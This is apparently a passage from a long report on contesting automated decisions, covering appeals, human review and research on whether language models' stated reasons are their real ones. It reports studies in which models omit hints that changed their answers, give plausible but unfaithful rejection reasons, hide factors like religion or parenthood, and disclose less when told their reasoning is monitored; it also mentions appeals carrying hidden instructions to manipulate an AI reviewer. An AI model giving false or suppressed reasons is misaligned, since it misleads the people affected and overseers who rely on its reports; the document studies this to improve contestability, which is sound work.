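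A chance to speak seems to be part of fair treatment, even when it comes too late to affect the decision. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley set work goals for 179 students. Some could give their opinion before the researchers set the goal, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who had no chance to speak.

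This finding is slightly alarming because an institution could apparently make people see it as somewhat more legitimate by inviting them to appeal and then ignoring everything they wrote, even though this would not make it any more legitimate.

Appeals against decisions made by software may not have even this effect. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several designs for appealing against a moderation decision in a large online experiment. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made people see the decision as fairer or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Besides disputing the decision, many participants used their appeals to question whether the platform should be moderating such content, whether software should do it, and why it treated similar posts differently, objections that a better appeal form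 would not address.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 267 participants judged imaginary loan decisions. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Both contributed to how fair the decision seemed overall. The study found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

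The two experiments are not directly comparable. Most people expect a bank to decide about loans under rules it can explain, whereas many doubt that Facebook should decide what they may say. This could be why an appeal helped in one study and not the other, although neither study tested that explanation. Both studies also used experimental scenarios, and someone who has actually lost 15 years of photographs may care a great deal about reaching a human.

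### Whether human reviewers catch the mistakes

Human review may make a decision more accurate even if people don't think it makes the decision fairer. Any improvement in accuracy depends largely on what information the reviewer has that the software lacks.

Reviewers who work from the same material as the software can be badly misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists assessed about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

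People seem more likely to resist a system's recommendations when they have their own sources of information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an American child welfare hotline where a fault made the software display some wrong risk scores. The staff, who also had information from callers, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

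People defer to other people as well as to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The last group were civil servants. None of the groups followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. A junior reviewer who checks a senior moderator's decision may therefore be no more independent than one who checks a classifier's.

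Overruling the software does not always improve decisions either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges made worse decisions than the algorithm would have, and the other 10% made better ones. In a more recent trial, however, replacing judges with an algorithm would have made bail decisions worse. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, gave judges a risk assessment in randomly selected cases. The assessment did not make the judges more accurate, but both the algorithm and a language model would have done worse than the judges on their own.

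The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, usually regarded as a small effect). The combination tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate.

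None of these studies tested appeals, which differ from routine checking because the reviewer knows that the user objects and, if the platform let her explain, why. A reviewer who reads "this is me feeding my daughter" before looking at the photograph has information that the classifier never had. Reviewers get this information only if the appeal form has room for it, so letting users explain may improve human review more than hiring more reviewers would.

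It would also help to hide the software's verdict until the reviewer has recorded his own view, just as an arbitrator could note hers before opening an AI-written draft. If the reviewer then disagrees with the software, the platform could require a second reviewer to check that the reversal isn't impulsive.

### Whether a second AI system may hear the appeal

Meta already uses AI in the process for recovering accounts. Its website promises faster and more consistent appeals, according to WMAR 2 News.

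There is a reasonable case for using a language model to review appeals. It can read a long explanation in Maltese at any hour, and it can review the tenth appeal of the day as carefully as the first. If a crude image classifier made the original decision, a modern model that sees the photograph, the caption and the user's explanation might well be a better reviewer than a tired contractor with two minutes for the case.

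Having a second system review appeals helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the original system wrongly bans 1,000 people and the reviewing system gets 5% of cases wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 50 of the 1,000 will stay banned. But if 400 of the bans came from breastfeeding photographs and the reviewing system misreads them in the same way, at least those 400 people will stay banned.

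Using a different company's model may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A platform would have to test its reviewing system on the original system's known errors, because a system that performs well in general could still share the original's weaknesses.

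People may also write appeals designed to manipulate the model, for example by including hidden instructions to restore the account. This would favour spammers, who can try thousands of versions, over ordinary users, who describe what happened.

The safest arrangement may be to let the AI system grant appeals but not finally reject them. The mother would get her account back within minutes if the system granted her appeal, and a person would review her case if it didn't. Most of the AI's mistakes would then favour the user. They could still harm other people, as the journalist's case shows, so a human should also decide whether to restore an account that Meta has disabled for threats. Staff would have to supervise the automatic approvals as well, because Article 20 makes no exception for complaints that succeed.

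Some people think a person should hear the appeal even if a machine would be more accurate. McConnell describes users who are desperate to find a human being who will listen. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, write that platforms have become faceless bureaucracies, which causes resentment. The wish to be heard by a person seems a weak reason to prefer a slower and less reliable review of a deleted comment. It is a stronger reason when a user could lose her livelihood or has been accused of child abuse, because she has an interest in someone taking responsibility for the decision as well as in its being correct. Where Article 22 of the GDPR applies, she may have a right to human intervention anyway.

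### Challenging the rule

Reviewers usually accept the existing rule when they decide an appeal. Appeals Centre Europe judges platforms largely by their own policies, and a reviewer at Bluesky could remove the "rude" label from the bus timetable comment without changing what the label means. Someone who thinks the rule is wrong generally has to join with others to challenge it.

Many individual appeals can together show a pattern that no single case could, and so reveal that a rule isn't working. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed disputes about reported hate speech that platforms had left up, including attacks on Roma people and migrants, and disagreed with the platform in 70% of them. It has shared its findings with the European Commission and national regulators, who can act against a platform's general practice.

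Organisations can also act for the people affected. The DSA lets users authorise a non-profit body to complain on their behalf, and platforms must give its complaints priority. This helps people who don't understand the procedure or fear drawing attention to themselves, but the organisation must still use the same complaint system. It may need to go to a regulator or a court to challenge the rule behind a decision.

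In 2020, a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. Civil-society groups, a trade union and two individuals had brought the case. The court held that the legislation violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The plaintiffs did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. In Arkansas, seven people who sued over how the state had adopted its home-care tool also won a ruling that protected everyone subject to it.

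Both of those systems belonged to governments. Groups have fewer legal grounds for challenging a private platform's rules, and the Oversight Board is one of the few bodies they can ask for a change. Meta had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. A response doesn't mean Meta adopted the recommendation, but the Board at least makes Meta answer in public. Outsiders can also influence what the Board says. According to SMEX, a digital rights organisation, the Board relied on public comments in the account case when it focused mostly on transparency and appeals in general.

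The Board cannot yet take appeals from banned users, so it depends on Meta to refer cases about accounts, and Meta has now referred a second one. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), a human reviewer found that an Instagram account broke Meta's rules with a profile picture showing Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders. The account's name also contained a racial slur, but the account had posted nothing apart from the picture. The Board is inviting comments on when Meta should disable an account because of its name or picture. Meta decides which cases to refer, and people wrongly accused of posting child abuse material would surely have chosen a different one.

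## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Suppose an employer uses a language model to choose whom to interview, and turns one applicant down "because of an employment gap". She appeals, explaining that she spent those 14 months caring for her father. A reviewer agrees that the gap shouldn't count against her, takes it out of her file and runs the model again. The model still rejects her, even though the gap was the only reason the employer gave her.

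### Why the explanation is a separate output

A language model writes an explanation one token at a time, as it writes everything else. No step looks up what caused the decision and copies it into the explanation. Employers have long complained about employment gaps, and models learn from what people write, so "employment gap" is probably a likely phrase in a rejection letter whether or not the gap affected the decision.

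An explanation that a model writes after deciding cannot have influenced the decision. If the model instead reasons first, in what researchers call a chain of thought, the reasoning becomes part of the text that the decision depends on. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) compared the two orders in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found no substantial advantage to reasoning first, although it might seem more trustworthy. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a model may process several lines of reasoning internally while writing down only one. The written reasoning can therefore contribute to a decision and still omit the deciding factor.

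An institution can partly avoid the problem by having a conventional scoring model make the decision and using a language model only to write the letter explaining it. The institution can then check the letter against what the scoring model did. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested this arrangement on German credit records and other data. Every language model stated at least 90% of the feature values correctly. But the two small models correctly identified whether a factor had counted for or against the person only 71–76% of the time, and their mistakes tended to be plausible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the most expensive models in the test, did much better. The rest of this section covers the harder case, in which the language model also makes the decision.

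### Testing a reason by changing the input

A faithful explanation states what drove the decision. Nobody can read this directly from a large model, so researchers usually test how its decisions change when the input changes. Chen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it lets an observer predict what the model will do with other inputs, which they call counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would expect it to answer "yes" about penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the observer, even though both answers are correct.

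Chen and colleagues measure an explanation's precision as follows:

precision = (changed inputs where the observer predicts the model's output correctly) / (changed inputs where the explanation supports a prediction)

The employer could test its letter in this way. Besides the gap, the applicant's CV mentions that she chairs the parents' association at a school and belongs to a running club. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the employer runs each version of the CV 30 times. (It could borrow a threshold from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, who also used 30 responses per prompt and counted an edit as a cause only if it changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points.) Suppose these are the results:

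| Version of the CV | Rejections in 30 runs | What the stated reason would lead an observer to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 | |
| Gap closed by extending her previous job | 25 | Mostly interviews |
| Gap kept, parents' association deleted | 6 | Mostly rejections |
| Gap kept, running club deleted | 26 | Mostly rejections |

Closing the gap reduced the rejection rate from 90% to 83%, but two sets of 30 runs can easily differ by that much by chance. Deleting the mention of the parents' association reduced it to 20%. The observer would have been right about only one of the three changed versions, so the precision is 1/3. The model appears to have rejected her largely because she seemed to be a parent, a reason the letter didn't mention.

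The running club is a control, since a model may react to any edit. Rastogi (2026) used a similar control in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Small open models answered quiz questions by choosing between short profiles, for instance of films, and named a fact they said a rejected profile lacked. Rastogi then added to that profile either a sentence supplying the fact or an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one of three versions of the experiment, the models chose the rejected profile more often after the supposedly missing fact was added than after the irrelevant sentence was (an odds ratio of 3.57). In the other two, the difference was not statistically significant. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile already contained the fact.

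Closing the gap might also fail to help even if the letter gave a real reason. If the model rejected anyone who had a gap *or* seemed to be a parent, changing only one of these facts would make no difference, although the gap alone would have been enough for rejection. The third row rules this out here, because she mostly gets interviews even with the gap.

A list of reasons for a decision can mean what the decision depended on, or what was enough to support it. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that tests based on these two readings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice between them should depend on what the explanation is for. Someone contesting a decision, such as a rejected job applicant, mainly needs the first reading, because she wants to know whether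 the result will change if she disproves the reason. If either of two reasons was enough to reject her, the employer should tell her both.

### What planted cues revealed

Early evidence came in 2023, when Turpin and co-authors showed that misleading cues added to a question, such as an answer attributed to an expert, could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic repeated the exercise with models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hints in multiple-choice questions. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint changed the answer in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

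Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 now scored 74.8%. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit this time, that the model may have changed and that the judging was more generous. The average for all 12 models was 69.7% under one judging method and 82.6% under another. These figures are useful for comparing models within one study, but they don't show how often a model's reasons are faithful in general.

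Young's comparison of models' reasoning with their final answers is the study's most relevant result for rejection letters. A keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, though the answers may omit the hint just because they are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, an employer that sends applicants only the final answer may be withholding the real reason while keeping it in its own logs.

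In practice, whatever influences a decision is more likely to be in a case file than in the instructions. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about someone's preferences, such as political views. They put it either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, and either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from sources such as emails. When the answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to disclose this in its reasoning if the information came from a tool, and also less likely if it had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably increase disclosure.

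This result is worrying for systems like Nevada's, which works from hearing transcripts and retrieved legal texts. A transcript might mention a claimant's accent or family circumstances even if nobody asked the model to consider them. But the study concerned advice tailored to a user's views, and a model may behave differently when it applies a statute to a stranger.

### Explanations of ordinary decisions

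Models can also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one sign of this, a model giving the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supporting it with different reasoning each time.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify what would change their own verdicts. Ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one statement followed from another. Each model then edited the text as little as possible to reverse its verdict, and judged the edited text afresh. The edit counted as faithful if the verdict flipped.

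Larger models did far better. The smallest Llama model reversed its verdict on about 4% of the film reviews, and the largest on 89%. Across the study, each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points.

This test is fairly easy because replacing "dull" with "engaging" would reverse almost any system's verdict on a review. A model can pass using general knowledge of reviews, without any specific information about itself. The employer's letter is a harder case because the gap is a sensible reason to give but not the real one.

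Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the models to list the words behind a verdict before editing the review. The edits then usually matched more closely the words that human readers had marked as important. The researchers say that this made the explanations less faithful, but their results are mixed. Compared with the basic prompt, it lowered the share of reversed verdicts in nine of 20 settings, including all six with the three largest Qwen models, and raised it in the other 11. Chen and colleagues similarly found no correlation between how plausible people found an explanation and its precision. An employer that chose its letters by how convincing applicants found them would therefore not be selecting for true reasons.

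The best evidence on more advanced models is also more encouraging. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the tasks used records about people, for instance to predict whether an employee would leave or a patient had heart disease. A second model, the observer, saw the first model's answer about one person and predicted its answer about another who differed in one or two respects. It did this both with and without the first model's explanation. If *A* is the observer's accuracy, the score is

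(*A*<sub>with</sub> − *A*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>without</sub>),

which is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, it removes 6 of every 20 errors and scores 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

An explanation might help simply by reminding the observer of sensible considerations, such as that chest pain matters in heart disease. To check this, Mayne and colleagues swapped in explanations from other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the model family. They conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That seems right, but the other models' explanations were still roughly nine-tenths as useful, so most of what an observer learned was not specific to the model that made the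 decision.

In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation misled all five observers into making the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that it followed a principle of not actively intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

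The observers in this study were all language models, whereas the reader of a rejection letter is a person. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used human observers as well, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. An applicant cannot tell from either study whether her own letter is one of the misleading ones, and would need someone to test it.

Mayne and colleagues also argue that tests with planted cues are becoming less informative because advanced models rarely follow the cues. A model that ignores a cue such as a professor's supposed opinion could still misstate its reason for rejecting a parent.

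### Faithful, permitted and checkable reasons

A faithful reason may still be one that the employer was not entitled to use or that the applicant cannot examine. Suppose the employer's published rule allows the model to consider only qualifications, experience and employment gaps. Each reason in the table has exactly one of three properties: it is faithful, the rule permits it, or the applicant can examine it.

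| Stated reason | Faithful | Permitted by the rule | Checkable by the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your writing style suggests you would leave within a year" | Yes: she gets an interview if someone rewrites her letter in another style | No | No: she cannot tell what her style suggests |
| "Other applicants had more relevant experience" | No: giving her more experience changes nothing | Yes | No: she cannot see the other applications |
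| "You live more than 30 miles from the office" | No: giving her a nearer address changes nothing | No | Yes: she can measure the distance |

The first reason sounds the most absurd but may be the most useful to her. She can't disprove it, but she can object that the employer broke its own rule, and her objection will be about what really happened. A cautious employer would prefer the second kind of reason, because it is respectable and no outsider can test it. She can easily refute the third if the employer has her address wrong, but that won't get her an interview.

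The employment gap is a permitted and checkable reason, but not a faithful one. This is arguably the worst combination for someone who appeals, because she has every reason to focus her appeal on the gap. She can collect letters from her father's doctors and prove everything she says, while the effect of the parents' association on the model's decision stays hidden.

A reason can also have all three properties and still rest on a factual error. The bank that mistyped an applicant's salary really did refuse her for a low salary, which its rule allowed. She could get the decision reversed because the reason was checkable.

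### Whether a good justification is enough

A lawyer might object that faithfulness is the wrong requirement. An appeal court usually checks whether the judge's stated reasons support the result, and does not investigate the judge's psychology. On this view, if the employer's letter gives a true and permitted reason that is sufficient for rejection, it does not matter what happened inside the model.

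The objection is persuasive when the rule settles the case. Suppose a claimant files for a benefit a month after the deadline, and the law bars all late claims. A model recommends refusal because of an irrelevant detail in the transcript, but its draft cites the deadline. The draft doesn't give the model's real reason, but she would have lost anyway, and a referee can confirm this from the date on the form. The real reason also matters less to her if a reviewer considers the whole case afresh and is free to reach a different result, because his decision replaces the model's.

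But the objection is mistaken in supposing that faithfulness has to be about psychology. The employer's test only compared decisions about different CVs. On Schauer's account, someone who gives a reason commits herself to deciding similar cases in the same way. If the model rejects the applicant almost as often without the gap, and interviews her with the gap once the parents' association is gone, the employer is not keeping that commitment. A court that cares only about justification has grounds to object to this. (Human officials may also give reasons that didn't move them, as the double-standard objection points out, but nobody can rerun an official 30 times.)

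The objection is weakest when the decision-maker has discretion, because a model can then find a respectable justification for either result. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one on the grounds that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A reviewer who read only one explanation might well have accepted it.

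They looked for such hidden factors in hiring, lending and university admissions decisions by seven models. A factor counted as hidden if it changed significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other and the model cited it in at most 30% of the responses where the decision changed. In the religion test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants, and cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. The models usually did not cite these factors.

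Arcuschin and colleagues treat these as systematic effects that need further investigation, not as findings of discrimination, because an edit can change more than its author intended. In their income-prediction task, Mayne and colleagues found that changes of sex, race or age did not make an explanation more likely to mislead. The two results are compatible, because a factor can change a few decisions in every hundred without affecting how misleading the explanations are on average.

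Running one application 30 times would often miss an effect of 3.7 points. Religion probably changes the outcome only for the few applicants who are close to the line, since most are clearly above or below it. Arcuschin and colleagues needed 2,500 applications to establish the effect.

Discrimination law forbids acting on certain reasons, so a good justification is not enough. An employer who rejected a woman because she is a mother cannot defend the decision by showing that her employment gap could have justified it. Courts sometimes look behind official justifications for similar reasons. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence suggested that officials had contrived that explanation.

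American credit law goes further and requires the real reason from the start. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rules for refusal notices, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of an applicant's car, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. When a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed, so the law does not accept a merely adequate justification from human lenders either.

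As Shanklin and colleagues explain, Congress wanted these notices partly to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to give reasons are less likely to discriminate. The notices could not do this if lenders were free to give an innocent reason instead of the real one. Faithful reasons have arguably become more important since a 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from the credit regulation. That test had allowed challenges to lending practices over their unequal results. The regulation still forbids lenders to treat someone worse because of a protected characteristic, but to prove this, a rejected applicant has to show why the lender refused her.

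A full rehearing by a person could make up for a letter that misstated why the model rejected the job applicant, provided that the reviewer doesn't start from the model's verdict. The rehearing would not help other parents whom the model rejected for the same hidden reason. Some of them will have read that their employment gap was the problem, believed it and never appealed.

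## Training models to give reasons people can contest

The employer found from edited CVs that its model had mostly reacted to the parents' association. The employer could also use results like these to train the model to report what it reacted to, so that later applicants would read the real reason in their letters.

Most attempts to train models to give contestable reasons use the same method. Developers run the model on an input, then run it again with one feature removed. They write a sentence saying whether the answer changed, and train the model to produce that sentence when someone asks. For the applicant, the sentence might be "Without the parents' association, the answer would have changed to an interview." Developers can use this method without a theory of how the model works inside and without judging whether the feature was a good reason.

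### One-word explanations

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried a very simple version. Two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, judged whether tweets were positive, whether one sentence followed from another, and what news headlines were about. The researchers blanked out each word of an input in turn and measured how much less likely the model's answer became:

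influence of a word = *p*(answer | full text) − *p*(answer | text with that word blanked out)

They then trained the models to point to the most influential word by naming it, blanking it out, or replacing it with a word that would reverse the answer. An explanation counted as faithful if the edit actually reversed the answer.

On the tweets, the larger model's score rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming, from 11.0% to 20.4% for blanking and from 30.3% to 59.5% for replacing. Across both models and all the tasks and styles, 15 of 18 scores rose, but none reached 60%. The scores stayed low partly because removing even the most influential word often leaves the answer unchanged. On the tweets, the naming examples that Doi and colleagues built for training passed the test only 34% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, so a model that had learned them perfectly would still have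 failed most of the time.

How well the training generalized matters more than the scores. Models trained in one style also improved in the other two, which suggests they learned something more general than a format. Transfer to new tasks was weaker and was reliable only for naming words. For example, training on tweets raised the larger model's naming score by 7.2 percentage points on the sentence pairs and 4.4 on the headlines.

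### Explaining the model as it is now

Training a model to explain itself also changes the model. The training examples describe how it behaved before the training, and afterwards it may decide some cases differently. Its explanations could then describe how the earlier model made decisions rather than how the current one does.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this problem, mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Their training minimises the sum of two terms:

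*L*(*M*) = E[−log *p*<sub>M</sub>(*e* | *q*)] + *λ* E[KL(*p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) ‖ *p*<sub>M</sub>(*y* | *x*))]

Here E means the average over the training examples. In the first term, *q* is a question such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" and *e* is the answer recorded from the original model. The term is small when the model in training, *M*, gives *e* a high probability. The second term measures how far the probabilities that *M* gives to responses *y* on ordinary inputs *x* have moved from those of the original model, *p*<sub>0</sub>. The weight *λ*, which was 1 in the main experiments, sets how heavily the training penalises this movement. The model should learn to give the recorded explanations while otherwise behaving as it did before.

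The researchers trained a separate model for each of three tasks. One answered multiple-choice exam questions with or without a hint such as "Hint: A". Another judged whether a Reddit poster had behaved badly, with or without an opening instruction that framed the story as someone else's. The third decided whether to comply with a request, with or without a statement of the user's role, such as a sex-education teacher writing for adults.

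The second term reduced the change in behaviour but did not eliminate it. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the recorded explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model answers B either way, that explanation is no longer true of it. In cases where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, Guo and colleagues found that the trained model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time on the exam questions, 82% on the Reddit posts and 63% on the requests, even though the training data never described that behaviour.

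On the exam questions overall, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour about 88% of the time and its original behaviour 78.5% of the time. Before training, the model scored only 14–18% on the three tasks, even with examples to follow. To test whether the new behaviour was just easier to describe, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain that behaviour. The copy also scored only 78.5%.

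Without the second term, the effect reverses, and the model describes its old behaviour better than its current behaviour, probably because the recorded explanations stop being true of it. With the second term, the model's behaviour on the exam questions still matched the original about 86% of the time during training, so it could fit most of the recorded explanations by drawing on whatever produces its own answers. Without the term, the match fell to about 54%, and the same approach would often have led to the wrong explanation. Training therefore rewarded learning the old pattern by rote.

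To test this, the researchers rewrote the explanations at every training step so that a chosen share accurately described the model at that moment. The model learned to describe itself when at least 70% of the explanations were true but not when 60% or fewer were. The researchers also copied internal activity from one run of the model into another. When this shifted the answer, it also shifted the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the second term and 0.20 before any training.

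This is good evidence, but the account is incomplete, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Faster training made the model drift further from its original behaviour, which should have weakened the effect, but the effect grew. The effect also persisted when they replaced all the explanations with ones describing a different model, Llama 3.1, although the two models' explanations agreed in only 53% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with the 70% threshold. The threshold experiment used random errors, and perhaps a model can learn more from another model's consistent habits.

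The effect would be useful to an institution that deploys a model, because vendors keep updating their models. When the researchers trained the model on other material at the same time, including friendly conversations that make models more likely to agree with users, its explanations changed to match the resulting behavior, and nobody had to record new explanations.

Hiring would be a harder test, because a model learns little from the recipe if removing a feature nearly always has the same effect. If belonging to a parents' association changes 4 decisions in every 100, a model that always answers "no change" is right 96% of the time and never mentions the membership. Guo and colleagues had this problem with refusals, where removing the stated role so rarely turned compliance into refusal that the model never learned to predict it. An employer could train on equal numbers of changed and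 unchanged decisions, but it would first have to find enough applicants for whom membership made a difference.

### From planted cues to ordinary questions

The recipe can also train the reasoning that a model writes before it decides. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a second model read the first one's reasoning and predict how it would answer a changed question. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to mention what had influenced its answer. They then trained the first model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that didn't.

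They began with planted cues, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X". To calculate their score, they multiplied the share of influenced answers that the second model detected by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly cleared, then took the square root. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, training raised this score by about 35 points on general exam questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the second model's detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

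In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had said he was saving, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her, and its reasoning did not mention her opinion as an influence. After training, the model concluded in its reasoning that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to fit her view, and did so. The training makes an improper influence visible without removing it, which is roughly what someone contesting a decision needs, though an employer may not want its own letters to disclose such influences.

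The results were much weaker when the researchers replaced planted cues with ordinary variations on a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. Training improved the second model's predictions by about 2 points. On questions about law and everyday ethics, even this gain came from answers that had become easier to predict without the reasoning. Predictions on the general exam questions did not improve.

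The drop from 35 points to 2 somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the two figures come from different measures and Hase and Potts chose variations on which the second model disagreed with the first about the right answer. But training on one kind of change did not carry over to the other, so a good result with planted cues is weak evidence about ordinary decisions.

Cues against an answer were also difficult. When a note marked an option as incorrect, training raised the score only from 53% to 57%. This is discouraging for anyone who has to explain refusals, because many of the facts in a rejected applicant's file count against her.

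### Finding causes that nobody planted

To train models on ordinary behaviour, developers need examples whose causes they know. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find such examples automatically. It has four steps:

1. *Sample.* Run the model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
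2. *Screen.* A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. *Investigate.* The second model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways, reruns the first model each time and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. *Verify.* A separate judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one investigation, a user asked the model Gemma 3 to explain some code containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma stated a range of 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs `a` and `b` but kept the arithmetic the same, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had misled the model.

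CHIVE also found false reasons in ordinary use. Asked to choose two television shows from a list of 14, a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses. An employer that asks a model to pick the best two CVs from a stack should probably worry that the order of the CVs will affect the choice and that the model will give a different reason for it.

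Each investigation produces a written explanation and a set of claims about particular edits. A claim counts as true if the edit met the 50-point threshold described earlier, and as false if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by 15 percentage points or less. The labels come from rerunning the model, so they don't depend on whether the investigator's theory was right. The 28,330 investigations that supplied one model's training data cost only about $26,000.

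### Better predictions than explanations

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to answer yes or no to such claims about their own responses. They then tested whether the models could tell when a planted cue had changed their answer, which the training had not covered. The cue had changed the answer in half of the test cases.

| Model and task | "Yes" when the cue had changed the answer | "Yes" when it had not |
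|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion on a Reddit dispute | 100% before training, 82% after | 100% before, 9% after |
| Qwen3-8B, cue in an exam question | 99% before, 83% after | 99% before, 53% after |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion on a Reddit dispute | 0% before, 11% after | 0% before, 0% after |
| Qwen3.5-397B, cue in an exam question | 19% before, 45% after | 1% before, 1% after |

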